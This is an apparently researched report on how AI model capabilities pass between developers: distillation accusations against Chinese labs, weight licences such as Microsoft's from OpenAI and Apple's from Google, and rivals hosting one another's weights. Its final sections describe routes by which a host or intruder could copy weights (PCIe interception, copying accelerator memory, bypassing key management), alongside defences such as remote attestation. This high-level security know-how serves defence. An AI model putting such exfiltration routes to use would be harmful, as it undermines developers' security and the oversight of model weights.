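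The US government took up the accusations in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memorandum on foreign distillation campaigns. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation.

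Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies list models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. The agencies may have meant the updates DeepSeek made to both models during 2025, but that does not explain how it could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, by mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can run without OpenAI's API. The campaigns may still have happened, but these problems make the advisory unreliable on which models were used to train which others.

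### Replies and doubts

China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. A ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions for AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Alibaba had also declined to comment on Anthropic's letter in June, according to Eastland's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*.

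Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and says developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. It objects to competitors distilling its models without permission, which also breaches its terms of service. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open-source Olmo 3 model, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the line between acceptable and unacceptable distillation has long been unclear. Researchers everywhere use strong models to write or clean training data, and Lambert's team did so for Olmo 3. American academics used to worry that this broke the providers' rules, but Lambert knows of no action against any smaller developer.

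Lambert also doubts that the campaigns explain much of the Chinese developers' progress. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on a major model and may have been the work of a small team. Moonshot's and MiniMax's campaigns were larger. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3. That much data could meaningfully improve a model. If exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, however, the total would be only about 16 billion.

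*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but disputes that Chinese progress would slow substantially without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would cause a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers such as Moonshot more than large technology companies that have their own data.

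The case of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, shows how hard it is to settle such a dispute from outside. Kratsios, citing information held by the US government, said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop the model. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers said the distillation claim lacked evidence.

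A model that calls itself Claude has very probably trained on text that Claude wrote. The name alone does not show which version of Claude wrote the text, how much there was, or whether Moonshot collected it through the API or found it on the public web. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thinks Moonshot trained on Claude's answers but that Fable 5 arrived too late to influence K3. The three agencies later wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. The public evidence is not enough to determine which account is right.

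### How close an imitation gets

An imitation can look better than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found these models competitive with ChatGPT, but on tasks that the training examples did not cover well, the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had picked up its confident style more than its knowledge.

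Reasoning models have since made better teachers, because their written reasoning gives the student a method to copy as well as an answer. For its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model about a twentieth of R1's size, on some 800,000 selected examples made mostly with R1. The student scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for R1. Large-scale reinforcement learning on the same base model, without R1's examples, reached 47.0%. The gap between student and teacher was wider on graduate-level science questions, where the student scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%. DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use its full reasoning, so a company collecting answers from a rival's API would probably do worse.

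Copying a model's answers without its reasoning may lose much of the benefit. Lambert argues that answers alone are hard to train on, and that this is why developers try to get providers' models to reveal their reasoning. In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, the student gained far more when the teacher graded the student's attempts than when the student copied the teacher's written answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of similarly using Claude to grade answers against written criteria. Because there were so few exchanges, Lambert thinks this was more likely a small experiment or a way to start training an internal grading model. Using a model as expensive as Fable throughout a large training run would cost too much.

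Distillation therefore helps most at the start of training for a new skill. Lambert's example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American models are far ahead. A developer could write physics problems, collect a frontier model's solutions and fine-tune on them. After that, its model would have to improve by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and learns from the scores. Those attempts have to come from the model being trained, so a rival's API cannot supply them, and generating them takes most of the computing power. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, the share of a model's ability that comes from copied answers should fall.

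The best model available is not always the best teacher, and training on a teacher's answers sometimes makes a student worse. Researchers who build open reasoning datasets have struggled to improve their results by switching to the strongest teachers, and Lambert notes that a smaller model often works better. If an open-weight model is a good enough teacher, the developer does not need a rival's API.

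In his April memorandum, Kratsios argued that distillation does not reproduce American models' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also wrote that it lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. A model can appear to match another without having all its capabilities if its developer concentrates on the skills that popular benchmarks measure. According to Interconnects, Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

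A model trained on another model's answers can outperform it if the developer adds enough good data and training of its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that China could "never get ahead" by distilling American models, but Lambert offers a counterexample from Anthropic. Its mid-sized Sonnet model at one point outperformed the available version of its larger model, Opus, and Lambert believes this was partly because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from internal versions of Opus.

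A model distilled from another model's answers may not inherit its safeguards, because the developer chooses which answers to collect and these may not include any refusals. Anthropic considers distilled models unlikely to keep the original's protections, although their developers can train them to refuse dangerous requests.

### How providers respond

Providers now withhold much of the information that makes distillation efficient. OpenAI does not show customers its models' full reasoning by default. Google initially showed Gemini's reasoning but later hid it, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. A provider can instead show a summary, which helps customers follow an answer but gives a student model less to imitate. Limits on log-probabilities also make distillation less efficient, and they make the attack on the last layer more expensive. These measures also make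 it harder for honest customers to check a model's reasoning or measure its confidence.

Account checks are meant to stop copying campaigns before they begin. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it says are the routes people most often exploited. It has also built software to detect groups of accounts acting together and to detect prompts designed to draw out a model's reasoning. The warning signs in the September advisory include use around the clock without pauses, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises these signs. Heavy legitimate users can show some of them too, especially if they run automated agents, so a provider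 needs several kinds of evidence before it can be confident that an account is part of a campaign.

The agencies also recommend making the answers less useful to a suspected distiller. A provider could limit the depth of the reasoning, vary the style, or send the requests to a weaker model without telling the customer. This avoids alerting the distiller, but a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would unknowingly pay for worse answers. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that do not affect legitimate customers, but has not published results on how well they work.

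A distillation campaign spread over several providers may look unremarkable to each of them. In April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to The Insider. Music Business Worldwide reported that Anthropic has asked Congress to make such sharing easier because it believes antitrust rules limit what competitors can tell one another.

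Lambert writes in Interconnects that it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely while the best models remain available through APIs. A provider could offer its best model only inside its own products, where it has more control over what customers see and do. Lambert expects no leading developer to give up its API soon, because selling model access for use in other companies' software is too important to the business.

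## Licences that give one developer another's weights

A developer that wants more access to a rival's model than the API provides can ask for a licence, but few have obtained one that covers the weights. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI is the best documented, although the companies have published only summaries of it and have revised it several times since 2019.

### Microsoft's early licences from OpenAI

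Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion. OpenAI announced at the time that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them (Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

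In September 2020, OpenAI agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services, while continuing to offer the model to others through its API (OpenAI, 2020). GeekWire describes this licence as exclusive. Other companies could already query GPT-3 remotely, so an exclusive licence must have given Microsoft something more, most plausibly a copy of the model that it could run and build on.

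Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Its rights grew with each deal but came with restrictions. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until that year. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, confirmed in November 2025 that such a clause had existed. Storyboard18 (2025) reports that Microsoft had meanwhile concentrated on supplying computing power, refining OpenAI's models and building smaller models of its own. The refining suggests that Microsoft's engineers could change OpenAI's models as well as query them.

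Microsoft could also have lost its rights if OpenAI achieved AGI, so nobody could tell in advance how long the licence would last. The Information reported in December 2024 that the 2023 agreement treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of generating the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The systems did not need to have earned the money yet, but Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding whether they could.

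### The terms of October 2025

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a summary of a new agreement that set end dates for Microsoft's main rights. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models and systems, would last through 2030 or until a panel of independent experts verified that OpenAI had achieved AGI, whichever came first.

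The summary lists several things that do not count as research: model architecture, model weights, inference code, fine-tuning code, and intellectual property related to data-centre hardware and software. This exclusion protects Microsoft's rights to the weights, because it takes them out of the category that expires first, though some readers have taken it to mean that Microsoft lost those rights. The same sentence ends by stating that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". OpenAI gave no separate end date for them, but the 2032 date for models presumably applies, since the weights are the main part of any model.

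Models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research are an exception, and count as research. Microsoft's rights to them could therefore have ended in 2030 or earlier, while its rights to the weights of commercial models continued. If OpenAI kept its strongest model in-house, Microsoft might have had no claim to it once those rights ended.

Microsoft can very likely run and modify OpenAI's proprietary models, although its right to the weights does not prove this and neither company has described the files it delivers or receives. Microsoft sells the models through Azure, its cloud platform, and promised customers "the same models as OpenAI" in 2024 documentation quoted by FTC staff. Its machines therefore have to hold working copies. Its rights to the fine-tuning code would also be of little use if it could not change the weights.

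The 2025 agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI, alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, however, the resulting models would be subject to "compute thresholds". Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, which engineers often estimate as

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

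Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations by this estimate. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds or explain what would happen if a model exceeded one. It described them as significantly larger than "the size of systems used to train leading models today", so they may refer to the size of the computer cluster rather than the number of operations. Either way, the thresholds allowed Microsoft to use OpenAI's technology in a model as large as any that existed in October 2025.

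The thresholds are also evidence that the licence allowed Microsoft to build some models with OpenAI's intellectual property, since there would otherwise be no reason to limit them. Microsoft could presumably start from OpenAI's weights or use an OpenAI model as a teacher, within that limit.

### What changed in April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence became non-exclusive. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud company, although they still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total that The Information reported as $38 billion.

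Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, also says the companies scrapped the clause. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times that Microsoft had given up exclusivity in return for certainty, and that it had royalty-free access to a frontier model.

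OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had begun winding down transfers of "frontier research IP", except for what Microsoft needs to commercialise the technology. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft is therefore losing access to OpenAI's research methods but keeping its rights to the models. This could be a serious loss for a company that trains its own large models.

| Term of October 2025 | Position since April 2026 |
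|---|---|
| Rights to models and products through 2032 | Still in force |
| Exclusive rights until AGI | Replaced by a non-exclusive licence |
| Rights to weights, architecture, inference code and fine-tuning code | Not mentioned separately; probably included in the rights to models |
| Rights to research methods through 2030 or until AGI | OpenAI is winding down transfers, with an exception for commercial needs |
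| Expert panel to verify AGI | Not mentioned; the reported end of the AGI clause leaves it little to do |
| Compute thresholds on models built with OpenAI's IP | Not mentioned |
| Revenue sharing until AGI | Runs through 2030 whether or not OpenAI achieves AGI, with a cap |

Because the April text is an amendment, terms that it does not mention may remain in force. The compute thresholds, however, applied only until OpenAI declared AGI. Removing AGI from the contract would have left them without an end point, so the companies may have rewritten or dropped them. The Irish Times reports that Microsoft will keep a non-exclusive licence after 2032, but the companies' own announcement, which is the more reliable source, describes a licence "through 2032" and contains no promise beyond that date.

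Microsoft was soon competing with OpenAI more directly. In June 2026 it presented seven models of its own under the name MAI, including its flagship and first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft had the broadest known licence to a rival's models, but HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reported that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch on commercially licensed data, without refining it with models from OpenAI or anyone else. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* reported that by July Microsoft was replacing OpenAI and Anthropic models with MAI in GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook. Independent benchmarks at the time placed MAI well behind both developers' models.

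Microsoft has since offered other companies a limited licence to its own weights. Under a scheme announced in November 2026, customers can adapt a MAI model but may run it only on Azure, according to Dobler (2026), in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*. Maldonado (2026), in *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*, names the telecoms company AT&T as one customer and notes that Microsoft does not publish the weights. Customers get more control than an ordinary API gives them, but if the weights stay on Azure, Microsoft can still switch the model off.

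### What Microsoft's chief executive said under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft over OpenAI's change from a non-profit laboratory to a commercial business. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, witnesses testified about the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified on 11 May.

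Nadella testified that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest, according to Piedmont Exedra. In return for its money and computing power, Microsoft received OpenAI's "know-how" and an exclusive licence to use and commercialise the technology, though OpenAI kept the right to commercialise it too. Microsoft could also take part in major decisions that affected commercialisation and place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, a number that could later rise to one for every ten OpenAI employees. These Microsoft employees could pick up know-how that is not in the weights.

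GeekWire quotes Nadella as saying that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" and becoming heavily dependent on OpenAI. He wanted Microsoft to have access to the results and to keep building its own expertise. In an internal April 2022 email, he had written that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, a reference to the early PC era, when IBM relied on Microsoft for software.

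In a November 2023 interview, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the innovation, as well as the people, computing power and data. He later testified that he had been trying to assure customers that they could count on Microsoft, according to The American Bazaar. The interview is weaker evidence than the contract summaries because Nadella had a commercial reason to describe Microsoft's position as strongly as he could.

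That same week, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to leave. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company by the day after Altman's dismissal. With the licence and most of the staff, Microsoft could have continued much of OpenAI's work without buying the company, but OpenAI's board reinstated Altman before that happened.

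Reporters disagree about when Microsoft gained rights to AGI. Luciano-Adams writes that the 2023 agreement already included them, while Piedmont Exedra dates them to the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI's summary supports the later date, since it states that Microsoft's rights "now" include models developed after AGI.

Nadella also testified that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control over the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (Waters, 2026). In recorded testimony, Michael Wetter of Microsoft's corporate development team put Microsoft's total revenue from the relationship at about $9.5 billion, Quartz reported.

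The jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), so its verdict did not settle what the licence covers. The reported testimony confirms that Microsoft has broad rights and received know-how, but adds little about who can read the weights.

### Apple and Google

In March 2026 The Information reported that Apple had "complete access to the Gemini model in its own data center facilities". The report's source was an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement, according to 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes*. Apple could use Gemini to make smaller models for particular tasks or for running on its devices. Those models could learn to imitate Gemini's internal calculations as well as its answers.

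This last detail is the strongest public evidence that Apple might have weight access, because such imitation requires Gemini's activations, which a normal API does not return. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* summarises the same report, so it is not independent confirmation.

"Complete access" could also mean several things. Apple might have a readable copy of the weights, which its engineers can study and change. It might have a sealed copy that it can run but not read. Or Google might have set up a special version of Gemini that returns logits and activations without exposing the weights. All three would allow Apple to distil Gemini more effectively than an ordinary customer could, but only the first would give it weights it could read and change.

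In June, Apple introduced its third generation of foundation models, which it describes as five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on Apple's devices, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, and three run on servers. Apple does not name Gemini in its written account of the models.

At a press event, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice-president for AI, said that Apple had trained four of the five models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Craig Federighi, who heads software engineering, said at the same event that Apple used none of the models Google deploys to its own customers. Both statements appear in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*.

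These statements confirm that Apple distilled Gemini, but not that Google handed over its weights. "Outputs" could mean written answers that Apple obtained through an API with Google's permission, or it could include the logits. The statements are also consistent with The Information's report, because Apple could have produced the outputs by running its own copy of Gemini. Federighi's denial leaves open whether Google made a separate version for Apple.

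The fifth model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, is the most capable, and Apple has said less about its origins. Subramanya described its quality as similar to Gemini's frontier models. It runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, with confidential computing to keep the data there private. Cloud Pro could be a modified version of Gemini, but its location does not show whether Google transferred any weights, because Google could have supplied a model for use in its own data centres without sending a copy to Apple's.

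Apple also writes that all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialised them. This foundation could be a version of Gemini, in which case Apple's models would be descended from Google's weights, but it could equally be an early model that Apple trained itself, or shared data and methods. The models have different architectures, and one generates images, so Apple could not have copied a single set of weights into all five unchanged. Apple did its pre-training on TPUs, but this is not evidence of a transfer, because Google rents these chips to cloud customers.

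According to press reports, the agreement costs about $1 billion a year and the Gemini model has 1.2 trillion parameters. Apple's account gives neither figure. It is confirmed that the companies are collaborating and that Apple uses Gemini outputs in four models and Google's cloud for the fifth. The claim that Apple has complete access to Gemini comes from one anonymous person, and a transfer of readable weights has not been established.

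Even on the narrower reading, the deal is unusual because Apple pays for permission to do what Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of doing secretly.

### What the FTC found in internal documents

The FTC's January 2025 study of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's partnerships with AI developers describes some of what the cloud companies wanted from them. At least one called its partnership a "bridge" that would help it learn to develop frontier models until its own became competitive. Executives at a cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made little sense to pay for both the partner's models and their own.

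According to the documents, partnerships could give cloud companies direct access to the specifications of the newest models, development methods, and processes for testing and deploying models. An early plan for one partnership included sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights" and making the developer's models available for research. One company called employees embedded with the partner "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about intellectual property and technology.

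At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. It expected this to speed up its development and help it learn how much high-quality training data was worth. This shows that licensed distillation between competing developers was under discussion before Apple's models appeared, but it is not evidence that the company held the weights.

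FTC staff were concerned that the partnerships could harm competition by making it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled staff, and harder for the partner developers to change cloud providers. The partnerships could also give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors lack. One cloud company noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it, and another document described the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

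The staff did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law, and they did not analyse the effects on competition. FTC Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson voted to publish the study but objected to its section on future concerns, which discussed possible effects. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, he argued that a quick study of only three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

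Ferguson's objection does not affect the findings about access to models or plans to train on their outputs, which appear in a different part of the study. The remark about cloning is in the disputed section, but it comes from a company's own document. It is therefore good evidence that someone at one of the companies saw the risk, but not that any cloning took place.

### Licensing a developer's models and hiring its staff

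A large company can also license a smaller developer's technology and hire the people who built it. The smaller developer continues to exist, often with new leaders and a different business. Such deals can give the large company much of what an acquisition would, and competition authorities have examined whether to treat them as mergers.

Microsoft made such a deal in March 2024 with Inflection, which developed the chatbot Pi. Press reports put its payment at about $650 million, most of it for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, moved to Microsoft to run its AI division and now oversees the MAI models. Amazon made a similar deal in June with Adept, a startup that developed AI agents. Adept's former chief executive, David Luan, took charge of Amazon's AGI Autonomy division.

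In August 2024 Google obtained a non-exclusive licence to the language-model technology of Character.AI, a chatbot startup. FTC staff cite a Wall Street Journal report that Google paid $2.7 billion in the deal, chiefly to bring back Noam Shazeer, a researcher who had left Google to co-found Character.AI. Shazeer became one of three people leading Gemini's development.

None of the companies published its licence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the buyers could modify the models or use their outputs to train other models. Google, at least, probably did not make its deal mainly for the weights, because it already had Gemini. A licence can still be valuable to a company that hires a developer's staff, because it may let them keep using methods and code from their old jobs without exposing the company to a trade-secret claim.

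In the largest of these deals, in 2026, the chip company Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to technology from Poolside, a startup that makes AI models for programming. Nvidia also invested $1 billion in Poolside at a pre-investment valuation of $12 billion. More than 100 of Poolside's engineers are moving to Nvidia to work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models. Poolside's founders, Eiso Kant and Jason Warner, are staying outside Nvidia and continuing their research.

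Poolside tried to raise $2 billion in late 2025 for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips but could not do so within the required six weeks. It lost the cluster and concluded that it would struggle to compete at the frontier without more computing power. Nvidia had plenty of chips but wanted engineers and better tools for building large models.

The licence includes Model Factory, the internal system that Poolside uses to develop its models. Model Factory is probably worth more to Nvidia than the weights of any one Poolside model, and anyone can already download the weights of Laguna S, one of Poolside's recent models. The other companies' licences may also have included systems of this kind.

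### The deals compared

In the table, "unpublished" means that the companies have not made the term public.

| Deal | What the buyer licensed | Right to modify or distil | Exclusivity | Duration | How far the two compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft from OpenAI (since 2019) | Models and products, including rights to the weights | Very likely both, perhaps within compute thresholds | Non-exclusive since April 2026 | Through 2032 | Directly: Microsoft is replacing some OpenAI models with its own |
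| Apple from Google (2026) | Use of Gemini's outputs; complete access to Gemini, according to one anonymous source | Distillation confirmed for four models; modification only reported | Unpublished | Unpublished | In phones and assistants, though Apple's models mainly serve its own products |
| Microsoft from Inflection (2024) | Inflection's technology, including models | Unpublished | Non-exclusive | Unpublished | Both offered chatbots at the time |
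| Amazon from Adept (2024) | Adept's technology | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Both worked on AI agents |
| Google from Character.AI (2024) | Language-model technology | Unpublished | Non-exclusive | Unpublished | Both offered chatbots, for largely different uses |
| Nvidia from Poolside (2026) | Development technology, including Model Factory | Unpublished, but Nvidia plans to use the technology for its own models | Non-exclusive | Unpublished | Both release open-weight models |

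## Weights stored on a rival's computers

Developers store weights on a rival's machines far more often than they license them to one. The companies that own the most data centres also build models, so a developer that rents computing power often rents it from a competitor. Anthropic sells Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 it has also used computers belonging to SpaceX, the owner of xAI. OpenAI's models run on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, and OpenAI has agreed to sell them through Google's.

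In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka (2025) noted that Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions and concluded that many of their data centres held copies of its weights. The exact number is uncertain because a cloud company can forward requests from one region to another.

### Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX

In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The site would give Anthropic more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold. SpaceX had more chips than it needed for xAI's Grok models.

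SpaceX published the main terms two weeks later in its S-1, the US filing a company makes before selling shares to the public. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. If the agreements run to the end, Anthropic will pay nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

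The agreements also cover capacity at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model at the time. The passage describes a sale of computing capacity and does not mention weights. But The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that most of the capacity goes to running Claude for subscribers. Running Claude requires its weights, so SpaceX almost certainly has copies of them in its buildings. The published terms do not give SpaceX a right to use the weights or indicate that its staff can read them.

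Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company reserves the right to reclaim the computers if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic, since Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

### Where a host could reach the weights

During training, weights change constantly and stay in a few closely managed clusters. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CLOAKLM* that a finished model is more exposed because identical copies sit in many data centres for long periods.

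To deliver the weights, the developer would normally encrypt them and send them over a network. Anyone who intercepts the encrypted file, or later copies it from the host's storage, gets scrambled data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on protecting models in the cloud, warns that a thief could keep such a copy until a stolen key or a breakthrough in code-breaking made it readable. Unencrypted backups elsewhere would defeat the protection.

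The weights of a large model must be decrypted before it can run, because methods for calculating directly with encrypted numbers are not yet practical for models of that size. In an ordinary server, the main processor decrypts the weights and sends them, usually unencrypted, over a connection called PCIe to the accelerators, the chips that run the model. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier attack, called Hermes, in which researchers recorded the PCIe traffic and reconstructed a neural network from it without any loss.

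The weights stay unencrypted in the accelerators' memory for as long as the service runs. Common software such as PyTorch and vLLM stores them in long unbroken stretches and reads them in a predictable order. Someone who copied the raw memory could therefore work out where each layer begins and what shape its matrices have, without the software's records. An attack called TunnelS copied accelerator memory through the PCIe connection whenever the connection was idle, without interrupting the model.

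A large model is spread over many accelerators, so data travels between them, sometimes across equipment shared with other customers. An outsider who compromised one of those customers' machines could gain a route to the weights even if the host were honest.

Maintenance gives the host's staff more opportunities to access the weights. They replace parts, update firmware and manage the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. They may also control tools that can shut down, copy or reconfigure a customer's machines. Changing a security setting could expose the weights without anyone logging in to the developer's system.

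Finally, the host controls the building, so a technician could attach a recording device to the PCIe connection or try to read the memory chips directly. Researchers have shown that some of these attacks work, but neither Jain and colleagues nor Habryka reports a case of a cloud company using one against a customer.

### Rented machines and resold models

How much a developer must trust its host also depends on who operates the model. A developer that rents machines installs its own software, decides who may log in and keeps its own records. If the machines come without the host's hypervisor, the developer controls almost everything except the hardware and the building. Anthropic appears to rent SpaceX's computers, since it uses them to serve its own subscribers, but the published passage does not specify who manages the software.

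A cloud company that resells a model runs more of the system itself than one that only rents out computers. According to AWS, the copies that Amazon keeps in its own Bedrock accounts include both training and inference software, presumably so that customers can fine-tune some of the models. The table compares Bedrock with an ordinary rental.

| | Rented machines | Model resold through Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
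| Who runs the model | The developer | Amazon |
| Who can enter the account that holds it | The developer, and the host if its controls allow | Amazon |
| Who has the logs and customers' prompts | The developer | Amazon, subject to its own privacy rules |
| Who controls the hardware and the building | The host | Amazon |

Developers cannot see Bedrock's logs, so they cannot use the logs to check whether anyone has copied the weights. They would have to rely on technical controls agreed in advance, or on audits and reports from Amazon.

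### Encryption and the key

Encrypting stored weights protects them from the cloud company hosting them only if the company cannot get the key. The most convenient place to keep the key is the company's own key-management service, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the company could bypass the service's rules and decrypt the weights. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account could also decrypt them by editing the access policy. The developer can avoid both problems by running a key server on its own machines, but it then has to build the server securely and protect its connection to the cloud.

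The developer also has to know what software will receive the key. Confidential computing lets the host's machine prove this, in a process called remote attestation:

1. As the machine starts, a security chip computes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software that loads.
2. The hardware signs these fingerprints, along with a new public key from a protected area of the machine.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.
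4. If they match, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can open.
5. A program in the protected area decrypts the weights and loads them into the accelerators.

The program that decrypts the weights must not leak them, so the developer must be able to inspect its code. The developer also has to check that the finished program matches that code, because a host that builds the program could add a way to copy the weights. One solution is for both companies to build the program separately and compare the results.

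*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a version of this system that Anthropic was developing. A small loader runs in its own virtual machine, and only the loader can read the decrypted weights. The rest of the software, which changes more often, sends requests to the loader as if it were an accelerator. The loader runs only programs signed by an Anthropic server that checks whether several engineers have reviewed them.

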